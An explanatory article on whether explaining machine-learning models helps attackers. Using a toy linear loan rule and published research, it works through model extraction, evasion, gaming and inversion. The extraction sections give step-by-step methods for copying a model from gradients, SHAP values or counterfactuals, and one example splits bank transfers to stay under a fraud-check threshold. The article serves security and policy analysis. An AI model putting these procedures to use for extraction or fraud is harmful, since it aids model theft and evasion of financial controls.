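# Does explaining an AI model make it easier to exploit?

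## What it means to explain a model and what it means to exploit one

Machine-learning models help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail, and also sort email and flag malware. Such a model takes a list of numbers describing a case, called features, and returns an output, either a label such as "declined" or a score. A training procedure, not a programmer, produces the rule that turns features into an output, by fitting it to past cases. In a large model, the rule is too complicated for anyone to follow by reading it. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain why a model produced a particular output.

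A declined applicant may want an explanation of the model's decision to find an error in their file, and an auditor may want one to learn whether race affected the scores. But the model's owner often wants to keep it secret. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) give three reasons for secrecy that they consider valid: the model has competitive value, people who know it may game it, and it may leak sensitive information about its training data.

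NIST (2025), the US standards institute, writes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that explainability trades off against adversarial robustness, meaning how well a system holds up under deliberate attack. It devotes only half a sentence to the point. Whether the claim is right depends heavily on what the owner discloses. People use "transparency" to describe disclosing any of several things, including a simple model, the reason for one refusal, a complete formula or a description of the security checks.

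### Four things that go by the name of transparency

Suppose a lender records three numbers about every applicant, a, b and c, and approves the loan when 3a + b + c is at least 10. An applicant with (1, 2, 3) scores 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, so the lender declines.

The lender's model is interpretable, meaning that a person can follow its decision process directly. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a strict version of this test, in which a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. The loan rule passes easily. But Lipton also points out that a model's type alone doesn't determine whether it is interpretable. A linear score over thousands of features, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

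An explanation is information that the owner releases about why the model gave an output. It usually concerns one decision, and it need not expose the whole rule even when the rule is simple. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, imagine a model that denies everyone with an income below $5,000. The lender tells a young applicant that it denies people who have an income below $5,000 and are aged 20 or under. By the paper's definition this explanation is faithful, because it contains every condition of a rule that the applicant triggered. The age condition narrows the group that the statement covers, so an outsider learns less about everyone else. The paper defends its definition on the grounds that the lender could have split its rule into two, one for each age group, without changing any decision. That is true, but an applicant who reads the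 letter may well conclude, wrongly, that their age counted against them.

Publishing the whole rule, or all the weights, goes much further. Anyone who has the formula can compute any applicant's result as often as they like without the lender knowing. They may still not understand the model. A company can release every weight of a large neural network without helping readers understand any single output.

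The lender might also disclose its defences, for example that it phones employers to verify b, or that a clerk re-reads every application scoring between 10 and 10.5. These facts are not part of the rule and would not help a declined applicant understand the refusal, but they would help a cheat. NIST calls an attack planned with knowledge of the defences an "adaptive attack". It wants designers to test new defences against such attacks, because many past defences looked strong against weak attackers and were later broken.

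Whether a person can understand a model is a separate question from who gets that understanding. The loan rule is just as simple if the lender keeps it secret. The literature uses the word "transparent" for both ideas. Lipton calls a model "transparent" if a person can understand it. Zhong and colleagues use the word for a model that outsiders can easily reconstruct, and they set out to build models that are interpretable without being transparent. The claim that transparency helps attackers could therefore be false in Lipton's sense and true in theirs.

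### Three explanations of one refusal

Suppose the lender decides to explain why it refused the applicant with (1, 2, 3). It can choose from several standard methods, which give quite different answers.

| Explanation | For this applicant | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 1, 1) | How fast does the score rise as each feature rises? |
| SHAP values | (−3, 0, +1) | How far did each feature move the score from the average? |
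| Closest counterfactual | about (1.55, 2.18, 3.18) | What is the nearest application that would have succeeded? |

The gradient is the list of rates at which the model's score changes as each input feature changes. For a linear rule it is the weights, as Milli and colleagues note, and is the same for every applicant, while in a more complicated model it varies from case to case. The gradient has to be taken from the score because almost any small change in the input leaves a yes-or-no decision the same, so the decision has no useful slope.

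SHAP is a method of feature importance, the kind of explanation that assigns each feature a share of the decision. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built it on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Imagine revealing the applicant's features one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much the expected score moves as each comes to light. A feature's SHAP value is the average of those movements. For a linear model with independent features the whole procedure collapses to

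weight × (applicant's value − average value).

If the average applicant is (2, 2, 2), with a score of 10, the declined applicant gets 3 × (1 − 2) = −3 for a, 1 × (2 − 2) = 0 for b and 1 × (3 − 2) = +1 for c. These add up to −2, the declined applicant's score of 8 minus the average applicant's 10.

The rule gives b the same weight as c, and b scores zero only because this applicant is average on b. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) illustrates this effect with a person of average height and weight. A rival who wanted the lender's weights would learn nothing about b's weight from this report, since any weight times zero is zero. The formula also assumes that the features are independent. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves it for that case and derives a different calculation for dependent features. When features are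 correlated, some versions of the method give credit to a feature that the model never uses.

LIME, the other common feature-importance method, fits a simple linear model to the big model's behaviour near one case and reports the coefficients.

A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that would have received a different decision. For yes-or-no linear rules like the lender's, *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) defines the exact version as the smallest edit that flips the answer. The applicant is 2 points short. The shortest path to the approval boundary follows the gradient, and the step is 2 ÷ (3² + 1² + 1²) = 2/11 of the gradient, or about (0.55, 0.18, 0.18). Adding that to (1, 2, 3) gives the figure in the table.

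But which edit is smallest depends on how the lender measures distance. If the lender instead adds up the changes to the separate features, the smallest edit raises a alone by two thirds, to (1.67, 2, 3). An applicant would probably find that version more useful, because it gives them one thing to work on. It also reveals less about the model. The straight-line edit has the same proportions as the weights, 3 to 1 to 1, whereas the edit to a alone shows only that a is the most effective feature to change and how far it has to move.

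An explanation that suits a researcher may not suit an applicant. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025), a review of 57 studies, reports that commercial machine-learning platforms widely offer feature-importance scores, but that ordinary users find them hard to understand. People find explanations by example, including counterfactuals, more intuitive.

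### Why "black-box" and "white-box" are too coarse

Security researchers usually classify an attack by what the attacker knows. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about it and can only send queries and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

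These labels work tolerably well for a service that returns only decisions, but not for one that also returns explanations. Suppose the lender keeps its weights on a locked server and runs an online form that returns the gradient of the score with each decision. The textbook label is black-box, because an outsider has no access to the server. Yet the first reply contains (3, 1, 1), which are the weights. Only the cut-off of 10 remains secret, and an outsider could soon narrow it down with a handful of yes-or-no answers on either side of it. Milli and colleagues call such a service an "explanation API", an API being an interface through which other software can send queries.

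Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a "systematization of knowledge" covering 25 published attacks that use explanations, argue that either label misleads here. "Black-box" understates what the attacker receives, and "white-box" wrongly implies that the attacker can open up the model. They propose recording two things separately: what the attacker knows about the model, and what the deployed service returns. Their full description of an attack has six parts, which they write as

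T = ⟨G, K_M, O, A_E, K_D, Q⟩.

G is the attacker's goal, K_M the attacker's knowledge of the model, O the output that the service returns (a label, a score), A_E how the attacker gets an explanation, K_D any other data the attacker has, and Q the number of queries and the freedom to adapt them. The notation is clumsy, but it stops people from comparing two "black-box" attacks when one attacker saw a yes or a no and the other saw a full gradient.

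### Five kinds of exploitation

Evasion means altering an input so that the model misclassifies it. A spammer rewords a message until the filter lets it through, or somebody puts stickers on a road sign so that a car's camera misreads it. In the lender's case, an applicant might doctor a payslip to raise *a* to 1.67. Evasion harms the model's operator and anyone relying on the model, such as a person whose computer is infected by malware the model missed.

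Gaming is less clearly an attack. It means changing one's observed behaviour to get a better decision without changing what the decision is meant to measure. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from a finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school used that to pick its pupils, parents could buy books that nobody reads. Lipton gives an example from credit scoring: a borrower can ask for a higher credit limit and go on spending as before, which improves the debt ratio but not the ability to repay. If the lender's model relied on that ratio, a declined applicant could get approved by requesting a higher limit.

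Paying off the debt would also raise *a*, but that is not gaming, because the applicant has become a safer borrower. Since *a* changes in the same way in both cases, gaming is hard to measure, even though it is easy to allege. When applicants do game the model, the lender takes on riskier borrowers than its scores suggest. If it responds by raising the cut-off, applicants who never gamed the model may be refused loans. Hardt and colleagues founded a line of theory on this problem, called strategic classification, which studies how to classify people who change their features in response to the classifier.

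Model extraction means building a working copy of a model from its outputs. It normally harms the owner, who paid for the data and the training. NIST adds that extraction is often a step toward other attacks, because an attacker can study the copy at leisure and plan evasion or privacy attacks with close to white-box knowledge.

Membership inference can harm individuals. The attacker already has somebody's record and works out whether it was in the training data. How much this harms the person depends on the data. NIST's example is a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where knowing that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

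Model inversion means reconstructing all or part of a private record from a model's outputs or explanations. Someone who has the declined applicant's SHAP report needs only the lender's weights and averages to run the formula backwards and turn (−3, 0, +1) into (1, 2, 3), the applicant's entire file. The person exposed need not have been in the training data. Oksuz and colleagues insist on this distinction, since a method that protects training records does nothing for someone who only applied for a loan.

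NIST classifies evasion as an integrity violation, and extraction, membership inference and reconstruction as privacy compromises. Its index of attacks has no entry for gaming. Classifying extraction under "privacy" is standard in the field, but it puts a company's trade secret in the same category as a patient's diagnosis, so a statement that explanations "threaten privacy" could refer to either.

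Forging an explanation differs from all five because it leaves the decision rule unchanged and falsifies the account of it. A lender that secretly scores by postcode might give its auditor a report attributing the scores to a, b and c. The victim is whoever trusts the report, and the attacker may be the model's own operator. Forgery depends on someone believing an inaccurate explanation, whereas extraction and gaming benefit from accurate ones. The survey by Oksuz and colleagues excludes attacks that only manipulate explanations.

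### Five ways to get hold of an explanation

Before attackers can use an explanation, they need access to one. Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five ways to get that access, which matters because a measure that blocks one can leave the others open.

The obvious way for an attacker to get an explanation is from the service itself. The attacker sends the lender an application and gets back the gradient or the SHAP values along with the decision. Most of the attacks in their survey work this way. The lender can limit what it returns, to whom, or how often.

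An attacker can also derive an explanation that the service never offered. One way is to submit many made-up applications, train a surrogate model to imitate the lender's model from the answers, and then explain the surrogate. Shutting down the lender's explanation page would do little to stop this attack.

An attacker can also obtain someone else's report. The lender may send an accurate explanation to an honest customer, who then posts it online to complain or has it stolen from their email. Limits on queries don't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to query the lender about that customer. The risk depends on how people store and share the reports.

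Privileged access covers quantities that outsiders cannot normally compute. The survey's example is self-influence, which measures how much a training record affects the model's treatment of that record. Computing it requires the model and details of its training, so the attacker would have to be an insider or an auditor with broad permissions.

The remaining path is a simplified model that some owners publish to approximate how the real one behaves across all cases. Once it is published, nobody has to query the real model, and the owner cannot take the simplified one back.

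Oksuz and colleagues drew up this list for extraction, membership inference and inversion, the only attacks they survey, but it also applies to others. A spammer who wants to evade a filter, for example, can get explanations by the same routes. Oksuz and colleagues also ask researchers to name three roles in every scenario: the caller who sends the query, the data subject whose record the explanation concerns, and the adversary. Often one party fills all three, as when a rival firm submits invented applications. With the leaked report, the adversary may practise on their own applications and then reconstruct a stranger's record.

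### Marginal leakage

Attackers had plenty of success against models that explained nothing. The fact that an attack with explanations works therefore doesn't show that the explanations are to blame. The quantity to look for is marginal leakage, the gain in attack success due to the explanation alone, with everything else held fixed. Oksuz and colleagues write it as

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q).

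M measures the success of the attack A, such as how often a stolen copy agrees with the original. The attacker sees the ordinary output o, has background knowledge K and may send Q queries. The two terms differ only in the explanation e. If M instead measures the attacker's error, the sign flips.

The loan rule shows how much marginal leakage depends on the terms of the comparison. Suppose the lender's form returns the score for each application, the attacker knows that the rule is linear, and M counts how many of the three weights the attacker recovers exactly. One query without an explanation gives the attacker a single equation in several unknowns, which isn't enough to recover any of the weights. If the query also returns the gradient, the attacker recovers all three, so marginal leakage is 3, the maximum.

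With four queries, the attacker can submit (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), get scores of 0, 3, 1 and 1, and work out every weight by subtraction without an explanation. The gradient adds nothing, so marginal leakage is 0. If the lender then stops showing scores and returns only yes or no, the attack without an explanation gets much harder and the gradient becomes valuable again, even though the rule and the explanation are the same in all of these cases.

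Few published attacks report a comparison this clean. Researchers who add explanations to an attack often improve its query strategy or optimizer at the same time, so the headline result combines both effects. Oksuz and colleagues cite a 2024 membership-inference attack by Han Liu and colleagues, who also ran their attack without explanations and found that it still beat older methods by a good margin. Query counts are also hard to compare. A single request for a SHAP or LIME report can trigger many evaluations of the model inside the service, so an attacker who sends 100 queries with explanations may benefit from far more than 100 evaluations.

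## The argument that explanations help adversaries, premise by premise

Police forces, tax offices, credit bureaus and insurers have all refused to say how they make decisions on the grounds that people would cheat. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, collect examples. The head of the FBI's tracking-technology unit swore in an affidavit that discussing phone-tracking equipment in court could lead suspects to develop countermeasures. The US tax authority scores every return to decide whom to audit, and keeps both the method and the scores secret. The two law professors complain that people who argue this way rarely spell out the costs and benefits. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

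1. An explanation tells an attacker something about the rule that the bare decision does not.
2. That knowledge lowers the cost of a manipulation the attacker wants to carry out.
3. The attacker could not get the knowledge about as cheaply some other way.
4. The operator cannot cancel the advantage, either by redesigning the model or by fixing flaws that outsiders find because the model is open.

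If all four premises hold, explaining the model makes it easier to exploit on balance. This argument is harder to dismiss than the slogan that secrecy is safer, because it takes into account everything the operator might do in response.

To illustrate the premises about cost, suppose a fraudster would gain $2,000 by getting one bad payment past a bank's filter. The trick costs $200, but finding out which trick works costs $3,000 in blocked accounts. The fraudster would lose $1,200, and so wouldn't attack. An explanation that reveals the trick would turn that loss into a profit of $1,800. If trial and error had cost only $300, the fraudster would have attacked anyway, and the explanation would only save them that $300.

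Now suppose a gang plans to use the trick a hundred times. It pays the $3,000 once, which comes to $30 per use. Secrecy therefore deters occasional cheats much better than professionals. In a similar example from policing, *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) notes that big drug operations learn from experience where the police stop their drivers, while innocent travellers have no such knowledge.

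### When one premise fails

An explanation does no harm if attackers already know everything in it. Cofone and Strandburg point out that some features are obviously relevant. Few mortgage applicants, for example, would be surprised to learn that income counts. But learning this wouldn't help an honest applicant much either.

Sometimes the information is new but useless for cheating. Cofone and Strandburg imagine an employer whose algorithm prefers tall candidates for a job restocking shelves. A 5'1" candidate who learns this can't make herself taller to game the algorithm, but she can object that short people may be better at stocking the lower shelves.

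The argument assumes that attackers can't learn the rule without an explanation. If they can, secrecy mainly keeps the rule from honest people. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. But whether the premise holds may depend on the attacker. A rival firm that sends a lender thousands of invented applications may not need an explanation, whereas someone who applies once a year might learn a lot from one.

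Even if the operator can cancel the advantage an explanation gives adversaries, the explanation still does damage until the fix is in place, and the fix has its own drawbacks. A bank that updates its fraud filter every night is exposed for much less time than a lender that rebuilds its model every two years.

Even when all four premises hold, the owner may have good reason to explain the model. The argument covers only how easy the model is to exploit, and Cofone and Strandburg note that the benefits of disclosure can outweigh the harm from some gaming.

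### Four rules that anyone can read

Publishing the speed limit helps drivers avoid fines by slowing down, which is what the limit is for, and gives them no way to cheat. Publishing the locations of the speed cameras lets them brake for the camera and speed up again afterwards. If the police ignored anyone less than 10% over the limit, announcing that would in effect raise the limit. A government can publish the rule without revealing how it enforces it.

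Tax audits are a harder case. If the tax office announces that it will audit every return with deductions above $10,000, a dishonest taxpayer can safely invent $9,900 in deductions. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, whom Cofone and Strandburg quote, warned that once people know whom the auditors target, everyone else will cheat more.

Now suppose that the office also audits a random 5% of the remaining returns, and that an audit always uncovers the fraud. Someone who evades $1,000 keeps it 95% of the time. The rest of the time they repay the tax and also pay a fine F. Cheating pays on average if

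0.95 × 1,000 > 0.05 × F,

that is, if the fine is below $19,000. If the office audits 20% of the remaining returns, a fine of just over $4,000 is enough to deter. So random audits can protect a published rule, but only if the office audits a lot of people or fines them heavily. They work because the office makes the draw after taxpayers file. Even a complete explanation of the rule can't tell anyone whether they will be picked.

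The argument is strongest for a fraud rule based on a fixed sum. Say a bank holds every transfer above $10,000 for a manual check. A thief who knows the figure can send $30,000 as four payments of $7,500. A blocked transfer alone would not have revealed the figure, splitting the payment costs almost nothing, and a thief who looked for the limit by trial and error could lose the account.

The argument's weak point is that thieves can guess what a bank monitors. Cofone and Strandburg quote fraud researchers who assume that a thief already suspects the bank monitors amounts. Bambauer and Zarsky cite the security writer Bruce Schneier, who advises people avoiding surveillance to keep their payments below reporting thresholds. Knowing the exact threshold still helps, because a cautious thief who guessed $500 would need 60 transfers.

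The bank can also change the rule to add up all the transfers from an account over a week. The four payments would then total $30,000 and trigger the check. The thief would need more accounts or more weeks, and the victim would have more time to notice. A bank that can't make this change has a good reason to keep its threshold secret.

Publishing a cipher's method, by contrast, gives attackers little they can use. A cipher scrambles a message using a method and a key, and with a good cipher, an eavesdropper who knows the method but not the key still can't read the message. Publishing the method also lets outside experts look for mistakes before people rely on the cipher.

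### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security engineers often cite Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule for designing ciphers, when they argue against secrecy in general. It is one of six requirements for a military cipher that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). In the English translation given in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, the requirement is that the system must not demand secrecy and "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands".

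The next requirement on the list, that the correspondents must be able to change the key at will, gets less attention, but the principle depends on it. If the enemy captures a key, the army picks a new one, and the enemy again knows only the method.

Kerckhoffs asked designers to assume that the enemy would get hold of their cipher, but he didn't ask anyone to publish it. According to the textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, the reason for the assumption is that cryptosystems inevitably end up in enemy hands through mistakes, espionage, capture or reverse engineering.

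That assumption applies quite well to AI models. A lender would be unwise to rely on nobody ever working out its rule. But the lender has nothing like a key to change. A cipher's key is an arbitrary secret unrelated to the messages' content, so it is easy to replace and the change makes no difference to the people writing them. A model's weights are the rule itself, and training set them to values that give good answers. The lender in the earlier example weights its three features 3, 1 and 1. It could confuse cheats by switching to 1, 3 and 1, but then it would lend to the wrong people.

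#### Retraining and randomisation as substitutes for a key

Retraining can remove a weakness specific to one version of a model, such as an oddly placed threshold. It is less likely to remove a weakness that comes from the data or the task, because the new model will tend to learn it again.

There is evidence that separately built models share weaknesses. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested nine attacks across 181 image classifiers. The attacker plans each attack on a surrogate, or stand-in model, then tries it on the target. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, undefended models normally got about 6% of the images wrong. Attacks planned on other undefended models raised that to 77%. An attack planned on last month's model may therefore well work on this month's, whereas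 an old encryption key can't decrypt a message encrypted with a new one. Loan or fraud models could behave differently from these image classifiers.

Bambauer and Zarsky raise another problem with frequent changes. The changes make gaming harder, but this favours the most dedicated gamers and those with the most resources, who can keep reverse-engineering the rule.

Randomisation is closer to a real key, because the operator can make a new secret draw as often as it likes. Suppose the bank publishes a range of $5,000 to $10,000 and picks a new threshold from it each day, with every value equally likely. A $7,500 payment then has a 50% chance of being held, and four sent on different days have a 1 in 16 chance of all getting through. This makes payments between $5,000 and $10,000 risky for the thief, but six payments of $5,000 would still always get through, and the bank has to check more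 honest customers than before.

Randomness is also better suited to choosing which cases to check than to deciding their outcomes. Few people would accept a lender that turned down 5% of its good applicants at random to make its decisions harder for cheats to predict. The law sometimes forbids randomness too. Bambauer and Zarsky note that the US Constitution bars police from using random, suspicionless stops to confuse criminals about what officers look for.

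#### Keeping the defences secret

An operator who can't replace the model might at least hide how it is protected. Fenaux and colleagues tested how much it helps an attacker to know only whether the target has a defence against such attacks. At first sight, it helps a lot. Attacks planned on defended surrogates raised the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 models by 8.1 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for attacks planned on undefended surrogates.

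But an attacker who isn't told can still make a sensible guess. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to compare an attacker who knows the defender's choice with one who must choose a surrogate without knowing it. Knowing the choice gained the attacker an average of 0.46 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on ImageNet, a larger image collection. When the attacker could also pick the best of the nine attacks, the gain was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

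This may be because defended models made fewer errors under attack, on average, in their CIFAR-10 tests, whichever kind of surrogate the attacker used, so an attacker should expect a defence anyway. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that even this much transparency can damage security. Their results support that, but the damage is tiny. Combining several different defences, as they suggest operators do, looks more valuable than hiding whether there is one.

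### When disclosure leads to harmful gaming

Legal scholars have looked more closely at decisions about people. Bambauer and Zarsky point out that a decision-maker usually can't observe what it wants to know, such as whether someone will repay a loan. It has to rely on proxies, which are measurable things that tend to go along with what it wants to know. People game the decision by changing the proxy without changing what it stands for. For example, if an insurer uses fitness trackers to reward exercise, a customer can earn the reward without exercising by putting the tracker on a dog.

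They sort gaming into four moves and illustrate three of them with US police guidelines for spotting drug couriers, which told officers to look for a car key alone on its ring, fast-food bags and an air freshener. Traffickers who learn this can stay off the watched motorways (avoidance), tidy the car and add keys to the ring (altered conduct), or send out decoy cars full of rubbish but no drugs (obfuscation). The fourth move, altered input, means falsifying the data, as when somebody lies on a tax return.

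Operators can respond to gaming by disclosing less, collecting more data, making the model more complex, changing it often or relying on things that people can't easily change. Bambauer and Zarsky doubt that any of this will restore the accuracy the model would have had without gaming. The responses also hurt bystanders. If a lender puts more weight on postcodes because they are hard to fake, people in poor neighbourhoods may find it harder to borrow.

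Bambauer and Zarsky add that transparency laws can do harm in two ways, by revealing the rule to gamers and by making it harder for the operator to use complexity or constant change against them. This is good support for the premise that operators can't prevent gaming by redesigning their systems. But Bambauer and Zarsky don't endorse secrecy. They think gaming gives people some control over how others judge them, and they decline to rank that control against accuracy, fairness and efficiency.

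Cofone and Strandburg wrote partly in reply. In an earlier draft, *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency* (2019), they called *The Algorithm Game* one of the few serious attempts to analyse gaming, but said that it didn't go deeply into when disclosure would cause it. Their own answer is that disclosure can't seriously increase harmful gaming unless all of these conditions hold:

- The proxy is only loosely tied to what the decision-maker really cares about.
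- The disclosure concerns features that people can change.
- Changing those features is worth the cost, both one at a time and in combination.
- The change improves the proxy without making the person any more deserving of a good decision.

Most of these conditions are parts of the premise that knowledge makes it easier to carry out a desired manipulation. Cofone and Strandburg think the conditions seldom all hold. Avoidance rarely helps outside law enforcement, because people who want a loan or a job have to submit to the assessment. Obfuscation is usually too burdensome, and decision-makers can often defeat altered input by getting their data from third parties. The remaining option, altering one's conduct, has its own drawbacks. A drug courier who knows that last-minute cash tickets look suspicious could book two weeks ahead by card, but would then leave a data trail.

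Cofone and Strandburg are also more hopeful about redesigning the criteria. In their example, a software company screens applicants by whether they subscribe to computer magazines. Publishing that rule will attract people with subscriptions, but if the company switches to grades in software engineering courses and publishes that instead, applicants have a reason to study. Cofone and Strandburg suspect that some organisations exaggerate the threat of gaming because secrecy hides a weak or biased proxy.

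The two pairs of authors disagree most clearly about credit. Bambauer and Zarsky say that prospective home buyers who start using credit cards and paying them off are gaming, because this doesn't make them more responsible. Cofone and Strandburg describe a borrower who learns that prompt payment counts and starts paying on time. They see this as a lesson in good financial behaviour that probably makes the borrower more creditworthy. The behaviour is almost the same in both cases. Which view is right depends on whether people who respond this way later default less often, and neither article has data on that.

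Cofone and Strandburg recommend disclosing part of the model when full disclosure would be risky. A parole board could reveal that its algorithm predicts rearrest as a stand-in for violent crime. The public could then debate that choice, which prisoners can't change. A lender could name its data sources and features while keeping the weights secret. They say Canadian banks have published their mortgage criteria without any gaming, but they cite no data for this.

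Their case is weaker for explanations of individual decisions. They argue that complex models are hard to game because a person would have to work out how to change many features together. That is reasonable if the lender publishes only a list of features, but a counterfactual explanation tells the applicant which combination of changes to make. There is also little point in keeping the weights of a linear rule secret while releasing the gradient, which reveals them.

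The conditions also fit people better than they fit spam or malware. A spammer writes the whole message, so the filter's owner has no third-party record to check it against. Cofone and Strandburg treat altered input as a minor worry, but all evasion works by altering input. A rival who only wants to copy the lender's model doesn't need to change anything about themselves, so a disclosure could pass Cofone and Strandburg's test and still help the rival copy the model.

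## How explanations help an outsider copy a model

Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) point out in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* that people copy models for two reasons, which call for different kinds of copy. A company that wants to sell a rival's service without paying for the data and training needs an accurate copy. Someone planning an attack on the original needs a copy that agrees with it, even where the original is wrong. Most of the experiments below measure agreement, the share of cases in which the copy and the original give the same answer.

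To copy a model, an outsider sends it inputs, records the replies and trains a second model to reproduce them. Explanations speed this up because each reply then contains more information than a yes or no.

### Copying the loan rule

Suppose the lender approves applicants when 3a + b + c is at least 10, and a rival knows that the rule is linear but not what it is. The applications that score exactly 10 form a plane, called the decision boundary. Three points determine a plane if they don't all lie on one line, so a rival who finds three such points on the boundary can work out the rule.

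If the lender replies only "approved" or "declined", the rival can find these points by repeated halving. With b and c at 0, an application with a = 0 fails and one with a = 10 succeeds, so the boundary lies between them. The rival tries a = 5, which succeeds, then 2.5, which fails, and so on. Ten halvings shrink the interval by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which puts the crossing point at 3.33, give or take 0.01. The same search finds crossings at about 10 for both b and c. The weights are inversely proportional to the crossings, so their ratio is 3 to 1 to 1. This takes about thirty queries in total, and the copy is very close but never exact.

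A gradient gives the rival all three weights in one reply, and the rival can then find the cut-off by halving the search range about ten times. This still works if the lender converts the score into a probability of repayment. Milli and colleagues note that with the usual conversion, the logistic function, the gradient is the weights multiplied by f(1 − f), where f is the probability. If f is 0.2, the lender returns (0.48, 0.16, 0.16), and the rival divides by 0.16 to get the weights (3, 1, 1).

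An outsider needs two replies to work out the weights from SHAP values. The lender's report for (1, 2, 3) is (−3, 0, +1), and for (2, 3, 4) it would be (0, +1, +2). Each feature rises by 1, and the SHAP values rise by 3, 1 and 1, which are the weights. This method requires exact SHAP values and independent features, but commercial services generally return approximations.

A closest counterfactual can reveal even more than a gradient. The shortest straight-line edit changes the features in the same proportions as the weights, 3 to 1 to 1, and ends on the boundary, so the rival can find the cut-off by scoring the end point. For the applicant with (1, 2, 3), the end point is (17/11, 24/11, 35/11), which scores (51 + 24 + 35)/11 = 10. The rival now has the entire rule from one refusal letter. Otto and colleagues prove that this works for any number of features, as long as the lender uses a smooth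 measure of distance, such as straight-line distance.

| What each reply contains | Queries with 3 features | Queries with 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or declined | about 30 | about 1,000 |
| The decision and the gradient | about 11 | about 11 |
| The decision and exact SHAP values | about 12 | about 12 |
| Closest counterfactual, straight-line distance | 1 | 1 |
| Closest counterfactual, sum of the changes | 4 | 101 |

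These savings matter most to someone who has to file a real credit application, with a name and documents, for each query and will not be able to file thirty.

#### When the counterfactual gives away less

The last row of the table is for a lender that measures distance by adding up the changes to each feature. Its edit changes only a, so the rival has to collect separate boundary points. The applications (1, 2, 3) and (0, 2, 3), for example, both produce the counterfactual (1.67, 2, 3), so a rival who sends both wastes the second query. Otto and colleagues avoid this by using the first query to learn the direction of the lender's edits and choosing the rest accordingly. They need p + 1 queries for p features. They suggest that owners should prefer distance measures of this kind.

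Lenders might also suggest changes that go slightly past the boundary, so that an applicant who falls a little short of them still gets the loan. A copier who knows the size of this safety margin can subtract it, but must know on which side of the boundary the original application fell. Otto and colleagues therefore add a yes-or-no query to every counterfactual query and conclude that the margin provides extra privacy. The margin seems to add little protection, since an applicant who receives an explanation for a refusal already knows that the application was refused.

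A copier who doesn't know the margin can use a method from *DualCF* (2022), submitting the counterfactual as a new application and asking for *its* counterfactual. Suppose the lender aims for a score of 10.5 when turning a refusal into an approval and 9.5 when going the other way. The two points lie on opposite sides of the boundary, and the point halfway between them is on it. The paper proves that such a pair is enough to copy a linear model perfectly. But the method only works if the lender explains approvals as well as refusals.

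A copier who can't choose the applications and only sees other people's results can still work out the outcomes of some applications they haven't seen. A straight line crosses a flat boundary at most once. If (2, 2, 2) gets the loan and (1, 2, 3) doesn't, then (0, 2, 4), one more step in the same direction, must be refused too. Otto and colleagues give an efficient way to find every application whose outcome follows from a given set of results.

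These exact results assume that the service finds the closest counterfactual, that features can take any value and that the applicant could change all of them. Real services often use faster searches that return a nearby counterfactual rather than the closest one. Rounding matters less, because if a letter gave the counterfactual as (1.55, 2.18, 3.18), the rival would calculate weights of about 3.06, 1 and 1, which is good enough for most purposes.

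### Gradients of neural networks

Few valuable models are as simple as the loan rule. In 2018 Milli and colleagues extended the gradient attack to a neural network with one layer of h hidden units. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the d inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. The network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs.

As long as the same units are active, the network behaves like a linear model and its gradient doesn't change. When a unit switches on or off, the gradient jumps by that unit's weights, up to a sign. So the copier draws a random line through the space of inputs and uses binary search to find a point on it where the gradient jumps. If the gradient is (3, 1) on one side and (3, 5) on the other, the unit that switched has weights (0, 4) or (0, −4). The copier repeats this for all h units and then solves a set of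 linear equations to get the signs.

Copying the network from gradients takes on the order of h log h queries, where h is the number of hidden units. A copier who sees only the output needs on the order of dh queries, where d is the number of inputs, because the network has about dh weights and each output is a single number, while each gradient contains d numbers. With 100 hidden units and 784-pixel images, gradients reduce the number of queries from about 78,000 to several hundred, ignoring constant factors. The proof requires that no unit's weights be a linear combination of the other units' weights, so it doesn't cover networks with more hidden units than inputs.

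Milli and colleagues had no proof for deeper networks, so they ran experiments. They trained one copy to match both the target's gradients and its outputs, and another to match its outputs alone. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the copy of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 output-only queries. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, copying the same kind of network took 100 gradient queries, compared with 10,000 output-only queries.

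The savings were smaller on bigger models. For VGG11 and ResNet-18, two much larger image networks, gradients cut the number of queries needed to reach 75% accuracy by a factor of about ten. The benefit also depended on which network the copier used. Gradients helped very little when Milli and colleagues used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11. Gradients helped more when the copier had no suitable images and sent random noise. On the MNIST convolutional network, 10 gradient queries of noise produced a copy with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 ordinary queries produced one with 71%.

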